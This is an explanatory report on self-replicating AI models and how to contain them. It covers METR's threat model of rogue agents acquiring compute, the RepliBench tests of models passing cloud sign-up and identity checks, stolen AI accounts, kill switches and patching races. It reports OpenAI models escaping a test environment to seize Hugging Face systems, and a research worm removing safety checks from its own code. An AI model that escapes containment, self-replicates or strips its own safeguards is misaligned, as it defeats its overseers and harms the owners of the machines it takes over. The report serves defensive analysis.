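Zhou and Freeman don't expect these measures to keep every replicator out. They imagine a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices, a stronger model that breaks into data centres, or one that cheats people out of computing credits. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their advice to harden systems and prepare for replicators that never go away. Mirai's history supports them, since criminals were still building botnets from its code ten years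 later.

Changing the models looks less promising. Canal told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to stop an open-weight model acting as a worm. In work with FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, his company found that almost any published method for removing a model's safeguards works.

### The dispute over exaggeration

A month before the experiments came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year or sooner AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that this surprised many people in cybersecurity, and that the October post seemed to be the first attempt to explain how it might happen. The experiments fall well short of what Amodei described, since they covered 15 television boxes and eight emulated devices and did not show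 a model spreading through commercial data centres.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but thought Anthropic had somewhat exaggerated the risks. According to Mediafax, he told Reuters that running an AI model on cheap televisions isn't a major threat in itself. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm that finds its own ways in and needs no central service would be much harder to stop. The two views are compatible, since Martin was commenting on what the team demonstrated and Li on a worm that doesn't exist yet.

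Anthropic had commercial reasons to attract attention. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company, valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, and that critics had accused it of using talk of safety to gain an advantage over competitors. Engadget notes that the official filing came soon after the October post. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, argues that the post also helps Anthropic's case for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, since the one model that passed was Chinese and Anthropic has accused its maker of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic denies that it has ever called for a ban on open-weight models. Canal, whose company works for AI laboratories, thinks it more likely that the companies really fear one another's recklessness.

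These interests are a better reason to doubt the forecast and the tone than to doubt the measurements. The models are free to download, so anyone with about $825 for 15 boxes can check the reported speed of 0.39 tokens a second. The size of the danger is harder to check, so Anthropic's choice of a worst case deserves more suspicion.

Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, made the most detailed criticism. He told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but that adapting to different devices isn't new. Mirai ran on routers and cameras with several kinds of chip, although people had to prepare the malware for each one. AI could take over that work, which would make botnets cheaper to build without giving them new capabilities. Bailey didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated even this convincingly.

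He also objected to the word "self-replicating", because when a model is split over many devices, none of them holds a full copy. He said a true worm can change its form and behaviour, and an AI botnet would have to retrain its model to do the same. The Toronto worm is partly a counterexample, because it varied its behaviour from machine to machine without retraining. Its weights stayed the same, though, which gives defenders something fixed to look for.

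Bailey expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs or runs whatever it receives from elsewhere. Such a botnet wouldn't need to move gigabytes to every television box, so it would be faster and harder to notice than the worm Zhou and Freeman describe. But the model giving the instructions would need a powerful computer, as GLM-5.2 did, and its owner could switch that computer off.

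## Limiting access to computing power

The owner of the computer behind such a botnet could switch it off, but only after learning what it was doing. Compute access controls are meant to make that discovery more likely and computing power harder to get. They target the computing power a replicating AI uses instead of protecting the machines it attacks, so they could help even while most devices stay unpatched. The main kinds are identity checks by companies that rent out computers, limits and monitoring on paid AI accounts, better protection of login details against theft, and tracking of advanced chips.

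### METR's threat model of 2024

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, described how AI agents outside anyone's control might multiply. It reasoned that the agents could earn money, spend it on computing power and run more copies of themselves. METR thought they might obtain about 1% of computing power without running a lawful business, and that they would be hard to shut down because they could hide in small clusters of machines in many places.

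Nvidia alone has sold millions of data-centre GPUs, so 1% would be tens of thousands. Zhou and Freeman estimated that all two million Kimwolf boxes combined would match about 40 of these GPUs. METR's agents would therefore have needed to buy or rent powerful hardware, and so deal with sellers, banks and cloud companies.

Evidence since 2024 covers separate steps of this account but not the whole cycle. The Palisade experiment showed that models have become much better at copying themselves. Criminals have illegally obtained a great deal of AI computing power, mostly by stealing access. METR's agents would not have to earn money to do the same.

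### Identity checks

A model that copied itself onto rented machines would need an account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet. The UK AI Security Institute tested this step in 2025 with *RepliBench*. In one task, a model had to sign up with Amazon's cloud service and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card to fool a simple "know your customer" check, the kind banks use.

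*RepliBench*, a paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, found that the models it tested were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. Some had a little success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All failed the identity check, often because they drew a crude ID card in code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model overall.

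Those models are now old, and the institute expected later ones to do much better at the identity check because image generators had improved since the tests. A check that relies on photographs sent over the internet is therefore a weak barrier. Matching a name against government records would be stronger, but a human accomplice could still lend the AI a real identity.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The reporting requirement would not have covered most replicating AI, since running a copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The identity checks would have been more relevant, but the Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule. President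 Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal on his first day back in office.

Newer American rules on rented computing power are aimed at China. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. Data centres that already have the chips can need a licence too if they start serving a company headquartered in China. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require licences for remote use of advanced chips when it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

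Neither measure requires a provider to check every customer. But an operator has to know who its large customers are to work out whether it needs a licence, so the rules may lead to more checking. That checking would probably not cover small customers, which would include a new replicating AI.

### Agents that copy only text

An agent that uses a company's model through an account has very little to copy. OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in early 2026, keeps each agent's instructions and personality in a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes, plus any notes the agent has saved. The largest model copied in Air and colleagues' study was more than two million times as big. Watching for large transfers, a promising way to find a worm that carries its model's weights, would not work against an agent like this.

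Current agents can rent a server, install the program and start a copy there if their user has given them login details. The copies still depend on an account with an AI company, which can stop them all at once by closing the account. The server company can also shut down the server, and a card company can refuse the payments.

The agent could switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that a less careful firm runs for paying customers. To prevent this, providers would have to warn one another quickly. They would also have to distinguish the agent from ordinary customers who run automated tasks all day, which can be hard because a business that adds ten agents in a week can look much like one agent that has copied itself ten times.

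An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how long it can take to recognise a threat. During a security test, its models escaped an isolated environment and, from 11 to 13 July, took over part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that OpenAI's monitoring had picked up suspicious network scanning on 27 June, but staff saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and on 25 July halted all training and use of the internal model that had led the attack. Although OpenAI had full control of the model's computers, the shutdown came four weeks after the first warning. An outside provider, which sees only a customer's requests, could easily take longer.

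### The trade in stolen accounts

An agent or a criminal can use a stolen account to get past identity checks, because the real customer has already passed them. Google uses the term LLMJacking for stealing access to large language models (LLMs) and running them at the victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that the illicit use cost more than $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases, and a total of $1 million in the worst.

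One badly protected business account can be worth more to an attacker than a botnet of two million television boxes. One thief made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At the prices Air and colleagues quoted, renting 40 data-centre GPUs would cost roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day, so $100,000 a day buys at least 26 times as much computing power, before allowing for the AI company's profit margin.

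The thieves often sell what they steal. Help Net Security describes Jet Night, a service that offers supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google's analysts think Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys, the strings of characters that let a program use a paid service. Other sellers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to OhmyNews. Going by Zhou and Freeman's estimates, a small model needs roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens to set up a copy of itself. That would cost $2.50 to $5.25 at the highest of those prices, though the actual cost would be higher because agents reread their earlier work at every step.

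A replicating agent would not need to steal accounts itself if it could buy stolen ones from a reseller. No report has described an agent doing this, and the known buyers are people. Techzine reports that average prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026. Better protection may have made stolen accounts scarcer, or more criminals may want them.

How much computing power theft can supply depends on how long a stolen account keeps working:

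working accounts = accounts stolen per day × days each one lasts

An agent that steals one account a week will have three at a time on average if each account lasts three weeks. If owners notice within a day, it will have a working account at most one day in seven, and its copies will be idle for the rest of the week unless they have another source of computing power.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a botnet used leaked login details to make millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts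 and revoked their keys, so quick revocation hurts the trade in stolen access.

Large bills tend to expose thieves, so some try to avoid attention. One group collected keys that software developers had left in public code, then tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. An agent that spent slowly might keep a stolen account for months, but it could run only a few copies on it. A daily spending limit forces every thief to spend slowly. If the companies that lost $100,000 a day had set a limit of $1,000, each stolen account would have supported a hundredth as many requests.

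Most thefts began with stolen login details for a company's cloud account, so the remedies are mostly ordinary security measures, such as using keys that expire, giving accounts only the permissions they need, and keeping passwords out of public code. AI companies can also set usage limits and look for sudden changes in customers' activity. These measures work well against agents that depend on accounts but have no effect on a worm with its own model.

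### Tracking advanced chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exported chips easier to trace. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to trace them: inspecting facilities, having companies attest where their chips are, or making the chips send signals that reveal their location.

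One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server whose location is known. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

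In early December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The version of the act that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose inspections that are merely "periodic". If the visits were predictable, a company could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived.

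Chip tracking would be most useful against the scattered clusters in METR's account, where agents or their accomplices buy advanced chips and install them out of sight, because investigators would know roughly where exported chips had gone. But a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, so tracking wouldn't detect a worm that took over a university's GPU server. The bill also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

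### A worm that needs no account

The Toronto worm ran an open-weight model and was designed to use its victims' GPUs, so no AI company could have cut it off. Criminals and spies can also run open-weight models on hijacked computers. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's analysts suspect a China-linked group of installing open-weight models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where AI companies can't monitor the requests. In April, another attacker used an exposed login token to set up powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense.

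The cloud provider still owns those machines, so it can see unusual use and shut them down. The attacker escapes the AI company's checks but not the cloud provider's. A worm on GPUs in offices and homes escapes both, and identity checks, account limits and chip tracking would not affect it.

Controls can still limit how far such a worm grows and how capable its model is. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's eight-device test, has more than a terabyte of weights, which would fill at least 13 GPUs of the size the Toronto team used. Those GPUs would also need fast connections to one another. Few places outside data centres have such equipment, and providers are most likely to notice an intruder in a data centre. A worm confined to scattered single GPUs would have to use smaller models, none of which passed the test.

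This reply gets weaker as small models improve, and Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Compute controls could then keep a worm from running the best models, which might matter on well-defended networks, but they would not prevent the worm.

### Last-resort options

AI companies are building emergency shutdowns for their models, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A company's kill switch also works only on computers the company controls. If a capable model were spreading on other people's machines, governments would have to consider cruder measures.

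In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, examined three ways to stop a rogue AI: building a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy it, shutting down parts of the global internet, and using a nuclear explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse that wipes out electronics. It found that all three had mixed prospects of success and a serious risk of collateral damage.

A hunter-killer would have to enter many of the same computers as its target, so it would be a replicating AI too, with the same potential to go wrong. Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is a small precedent. It removed MSBlast from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its traffic disrupted networks. Shutting down parts of the internet would slow an AI's spread and break up models split across computers in many homes, but a copy on a single GPU server would keep running. The shutdown would also delay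 repairs, as disconnection did in 1988. An electromagnetic pulse would destroy hospital equipment and power controls along with the AI's machines, and an AI with copies on several continents might survive it.

Governments would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise from October 2025, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source emerged as a key need because it would affect how other countries responded. An attack by a foreign government calls for a different response from an accident at a company, and the two might look the same for days.

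*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Last-resort measures make sense only in the costly cases. Where regaining control is impossible, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI nobody can remove can attack fewer systems.

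## The race between automated attacks and patches in 2026

An AI that nobody can remove will keep looking for vulnerable machines, so resilience depends heavily on how quickly owners install patches. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, and an anonymous group published a working tool for attacking the flaw a month later. When the WannaCry worm began using that tool on 12 May, owners had had 59 days to install the patch, but many hadn't. The worm hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

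Owners were still slow to patch years later. Verizon, the American telecoms company, estimated in its 2024 report on data breaches that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government listed as under attack. A worm that arrived 59 days after a patch would still have found nearly half of those flaws open.

Critics of hardening argue that AI has removed even this head start, because attackers can now attack within days or hours of a patch's release, while owners still take weeks to install it. Whether they are right depends on when attackers have a working exploit and how many owners have installed the patch by then. Unusually good evidence on both appeared in autumn 2026.

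### How soon attackers strike

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says the time between a flaw's publication and the first attacks shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. In December 2025 attackers began using a flaw in React, popular software for building websites, within hours of its publication, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). Many owners of affected machines also reacted quickly. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure machines, counted 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December and 28,964 two days later, a fall of 63%.

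Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports figures from Google's threat analysts. Attackers used 141 of the flaws that became public in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, about 11 a month. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, as they seem to, the number of n-days under attack roughly doubled, from about three a month to between six and seven.

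The analysts say only that attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because the number published each month doubled between January and August. One flaw shows how quickly attackers can now act. An AI research agent found it in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of publication. Five more groups followed within a week.

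The zero-day figures for 2026 are less alarming than they look, because August alone had 22. The other seven months averaged about nine, hardly more than in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. If the average of 11 a month so far continues, 2026 would still set a record of about 130.

Attackers used only one in every 431 flaws published in 2026. If owners could tell which ones attackers would choose, they could install those few patches at once and leave the rest for later. But the proof that a flaw is dangerous is often an attack, so owners who wait for proof are too late to stop the quickest attackers.

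### Software that turns patches into attacks

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen criminals use a fully automated system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 17 November, Google announced that it had found one. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* describes AI systems that, without human involvement, continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack on it.

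The evidence came from a server left open to the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the program on it, which Google calls exploit_agent, used several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers. Day and night, it compared versions of popular website software from before and after each security fix. It then wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version, without waiting for approval. AI is better suited to this than to hunting for zero-days, because it only has to compare two versions and read the maker's notes rather than search a whole program.

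The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her group had identified of an attacker automating everything from finding a flaw to breaking in. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up to" go from a published fix to an attempted break-in. The server held data stolen from victims, so the operator had succeeded at least once, but that alone doesn't show how often the automated attacks worked.

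People still ran most of the attacks that Google studied. OhmyNews reports that Google rated the overall threat at a level where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks without human operators in three to six months. Google sells automated defences against such attacks, so it gains if customers believe the forecast.

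A case from late August shows how AI can already help human attackers. Attackers had found two zero-days in PaperCut, Australian software for managing office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, the security firm Huntress had used a language model to build a working attack. Three days later another firm, GreyNoise, saw an attacker going after hundreds of organisations, probably with AI-written attack code and an AI-compiled list of targets. In at least one organisation, the attacker took over the most powerful account on the network within minutes of getting in.

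Criminals don't need to build such tools themselves. ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit for testing a company's own security, appeared in July. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copies and modified versions, much as happened with Mirai's source code. The FBI warned in November that some intruders using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to controlling an administrator's account in under three hours.

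These tools have flaws that give defenders some help. They produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, and their language models sometimes invent targets. Google expects the tools to become quieter. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

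### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest test of patching in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reports that a researcher at the security company Calif found a critical flaw in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found that flaw and a second one. The two became known as PHP2Shell, and an outsider could use either to run commands on a web server without logging in.

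Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying bug since 2024 but had not considered it urgent. One of Wiz's founders was therefore only half right to say that people would probably never have found the flaws. Security specialists had long dismissed bugs of this type as too hard to exploit. AI showed that attackers could use them, which made fixing this one an emergency.

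The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The maintainers disagreed about how to fix the bug without breaking third-party extensions. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* (2026) reports that the work stalled and restarted repeatedly over months. After the August discovery, OpenAI, Wiz and others spent about two months helping the maintainers prepare a release, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

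Somebody posted a video of a working attack and an early copy of the repaired code shortly before the official release on 21 October. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's executive director, said there was no reported exploitation before the fix. Both statements may be accurate, since an attempt on a decoy is not a break-in, but the first attackers didn't need the patch to work out how to attack.

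Security researchers expected mass break-ins. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one early confirmed case, in which hackers linked to China took control of 25 servers in four countries. The attack was hard to run at scale because attackers had to adapt it to each server's setup. People also posted hundreds of supposed attacks, generated by AI, that didn't work, and defenders had to test them anyway.

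### Who installed the PHP patch

On 22 and 23 October, owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services a day, according to Censys, a company that scans the internet. By 26 October, IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports, the pace had fallen to about 346,000 in 24 hours. On 30 October, Censys counted 12.4 million services that had switched to a safe version since the release and 29.6 million still vulnerable, so about 30% of the total had the patch after nine days.

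Old software accounts for much of that. About 24 million of the 43 million services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older, for which the maintainers published no ready-made release. They published repaired source code for three old versions, but owners have to build the software themselves or find a supplier who will. Among services running newer versions, about 11 million were safe by 26 October and 8.8 million were not. More than half of those owners had finished within five days, a larger share than owners of Code Red's targets managed in eleven.

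These numbers have a large margin of error. Censys relies on the version that each server reports, and 57% of PHP services hide theirs. Some suppliers also apply the patch without changing the version number, so the count of vulnerable services is probably too high.

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison between sites whose hosting company updates PHP for them and sites on cloud servers where each owner installs updates. IPinfo, which sells data about internet addresses, followed 87,865 websites on PHP 8.2 to 8.5, all of which could have installed a finished update. None showed a fixed version on 22 October.

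| Who installs the update | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The sample leaves out owners who updated within the first day, so it understates how well cloud customers did overall. It also covers only five hosting networks and four cloud providers. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Both groups needed the same update at the same time, and the main difference was who had to install it.

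The cloud figures also show that patching slowed after an early burst. At the pace of the first two days, 61% of the sites would have had the fix after two weeks. Instead, a minority patched early and few others followed. Two-thirds of the cloud sites that stayed open were already four or more versions behind on 22 October.

We can use these figures to estimate how much faster attacks hurt defenders. At the pace of the last twelve days, half of the remaining cloud sites would still be open after another 67 days. About 49% of the original sites would be open to a worm that arrived after 59 days, as WannaCry did, compared with about 86% for one that arrived after four days, like the mass attack on PaperCut. By the epidemic equation, the earlier worm would at first spread about 1.8 times as fast.

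Changing who installs the patch matters far more. On the managed sites, a worm would find about 4% unpatched on day four and almost the same share on day 59. Attackers who are faster than the quickest owners can still do harm, as the attempts on the day of the PHP release show. But the much larger problem is the owners who would not have patched in time even for WannaCry.

### Five steps from flaw to repair

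Automated patching is the main response to automated attacks. Its effect is easiest to judge if we divide patching into finding a flaw, writing a fix, testing it, shipping it to users and installing it.

The best test of the first two steps is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final round, which ended in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code and wrote patches without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, which came from real open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied fixes for 11.

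The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. In October and November 2026, the US government's public database added more than 17,000 new flaws a month, about four times the 2025 average. If one such task could fix each flaw, the total cost would be about $2.6 million a month. That is trivial for the software industry, so the cost of writing patches is not the main obstacle.

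A fix that wins points in a contest still has to satisfy the program's maintainers, who must decide whether it breaks anything that users rely on. PHP's repair had stalled at this step. People kept this role in the work that followed the contest. DARPA had the teams publish their systems for anyone to use and offered further prize money for applying them to software behind essential services. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by the time it was announced in October 2025, and researchers reviewed each fix before sending it. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which led to the PHP discovery, also pairs AI with human reviewers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early use of a powerful model for similar work.

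| Step | PHP in 2024–2026 | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Maintainers knew of the bug in 2024, and AI proved the danger in August 2026 | A great deal, for attackers as well |
| Fixing | Work stalled for months, then took about two more | The writing, but not disputes over design |
| Testing | Maintainers had to keep other people's extensions working | Routine checks, but not every customer's setup |
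| Shipping | Some suppliers were ready the same day, others were not | Little, since the delay is mostly in organisation |
| Installing | Two days on most managed sites, over two weeks on most self-run cloud servers | Only where the owner lets software do it |

Distribution of the PHP patches went fairly well. PHP's maintainers gave the patches in advance to suppliers of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, and Debian, one of the largest suppliers, had updates available the same day, according to Linuxiac's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution, Emergency Fixes Released*. A popular source of PHP updates, maintained by one volunteer, had none available that day.

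Faster fixing shortens the period in which a flaw is a zero-day, but not the n-day period that follows. AI has so far helped attackers more in the n-day period, because it can read the patch within hours, while the owner of an affected system may not have heard of it. Finding and fixing more flaws also gives owners more updates to install. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products, predicted in April that AI would eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition would create a "critical window of risk". His prediction fits the evidence so far, though nobody knows how long the window will last.

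Some defences work before the owner installs anything. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which passes traffic to a large share of websites, began blocking known PHP attacks for all its customers, including those on free plans. As with the change that the proxy company IPIDEA made against Kimwolf, one company acted for many owners at once. The blocking couldn't stop attacks that didn't match the rules, and Linuxiac warned that no workaround covered every route.

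Other organisations took their systems offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised owners who couldn't patch quickly to consider doing so, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*. Finland's state IT centre shut several government websites as a precaution, and the Dutch parliament's site went down too. Like the sites that disconnected in 1988, they accepted an outage to avoid a possible break-in.

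### Deadlines from governments

Governments can also order owners to patch quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are using, and federal agencies must fix each one by a set date. The 2021 directive that created the list normally allowed two weeks for new flaws. For the PHP flaw, CISA allowed three days, from 26 to 29 October. In May 2026, India's computer emergency team asked organisations to fix flaws under attack on internet-facing systems within 12 hours "where feasible".

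The shorter American deadline started late because CISA listed the flaws five days after the patch came out. An agency that met it exactly would have been exposed for eight days, and Amazon recorded several kinds of attack on the first of those days. CISA was already setting deadlines this short before AI attacks of this kind appeared, including a single day for a Citrix flaw in July 2025, so the PHP case doesn't show a general change in policy. The orders don't apply to private companies, which own most of the servers.

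A patching deadline can cause harm if it leaves no time for testing. In November 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its customers had agreed to automatic updates, which are sent out quickly to protect them from attackers, so the mistake spread before anyone could stop it.

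### Patching without the owner's permission

If owners won't install patches, a defender could in principle break in and do it for them. Somebody tried this in August 2003. The MSBlast worm, also called Blaster, began to spread on 11 August through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 26 days earlier. A week later, another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw. It removed MSBlast, downloaded the patch, restarted the computer and looked for other computers to patch. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

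Welchia did more damage to some networks than the worm it was written to remove. It checked whether each address was in use before trying to enter a computer there, and these checks overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy's internal network, and in September it shut down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. It had the right patch only for English, Chinese and Korean copies of Windows, so it left many of the other computers it entered vulnerable.

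AI has revived the idea that worms could serve good purposes. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency who became President Biden's National Cyber Director, suggested it in October 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva. He considered it settled that AI worms are plausible, and thought it better to ask how "we will employ them, counter them", or combine them with other technologies.

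An AI worm could avoid some of Welchia's mistakes by choosing the right patch for each machine, testing the result and keeping its traffic low. But keeping traffic low also means spreading slowly, and a defensive worm has to catch up with one that started earlier. If both double once a day and the attacker has a three-day lead, the attacker's worm will have eight times as many machines for as long as both grow at that rate. The defender can take machines back only if the attacker has left the hole open. Mirai, for example, shut down the services it had used to get in so that rivals couldn't use them.

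Nobody could be sure that such a worm would follow its orders. The Toronto worm removed safety checks from its own code several times. A mistake on a hospital computer or a factory controller could do more harm than the infection, and the owner would have had no chance to object. Under the reasoning in the Morris case, good intentions would not protect the worm's author from prosecution.

In April 2021 a US judge allowed a narrower version of this, letting the FBI enter hundreds of American email servers and delete backdoors that hackers had left on them. Agents removed only those backdoors and didn't patch the servers. A court order resolves the legal objection and limits mistakes, but it works for known machines in one country, so it is poorly suited to a worm that spreads worldwide.

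Advance permission solves most of these problems. The hosting companies that IPinfo studied could update PHP without breaking into their customers' sites, because the customers had left those updates to them. Deutsche Telekom could repair its customers' routers in 2016 for a similar reason. But this makes the company that sends updates very powerful, and attackers can exploit that power. NotPetya began in 2017 with a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Companies can limit the damage from a bad or hijacked update by sending updates to a small share of machines first, though this leaves the others vulnerable for a few more hours.

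### Data centres, offices and homes

The race varies between the places a replicating AI might spread. In the PHP figures, data centres contain both the quickest owners to patch and some of the slowest. Where one company runs the software, nearly every site was fixed within two days. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a much smaller network, so two-day patching could overtake a worm that relied on a newly published flaw. It wouldn't stop a worm that used old passwords, and it wouldn't help self-run cloud servers, three-quarters of which stayed vulnerable for two weeks.

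GPU servers may be among the worst-protected machines. Google's analysts counted 212 new flaws in 2026 in software that runs AI models for users, such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter came from missing login checks or from mistakes that let outsiders send requests through a server to places they couldn't otherwise reach. Attackers had exploited only a handful of flaws in AI software by August, but a worm looking for computing power has more reason than an ordinary thief to try them.

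The objection is strongest for office servers that face the internet and that staff update by hand, like those running PaperCut. A company that applies patches once a month will be too slow to stop an attack that comes after four days. Inside the network, patches matter less than they seem to, since the Toronto worm entered many machines through reused passwords and careless settings. Jonas Guan, who built the worm with colleagues in Toronto, says worms act in predictable ways that defenders can detect and block at several layers. Barriers between parts of the network also give staff time to test a patch before installing it everywhere.

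Some workplaces have no patch to install. In October 2026, cyberattacks shut down refrigeration in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said most of the affected systems were older models that no longer received patches. Owners of these models can only replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

Home phones and laptops from large companies usually update themselves, and leaving that setting on is the most useful thing an owner can do. AI will still shorten the time attackers need, so makers will have to send urgent updates within hours instead of waiting for a monthly release. Many cheap television boxes and old routers never receive a patch, which leaves them open to even slow attackers, so their safety depends on internet providers and proxy companies instead.

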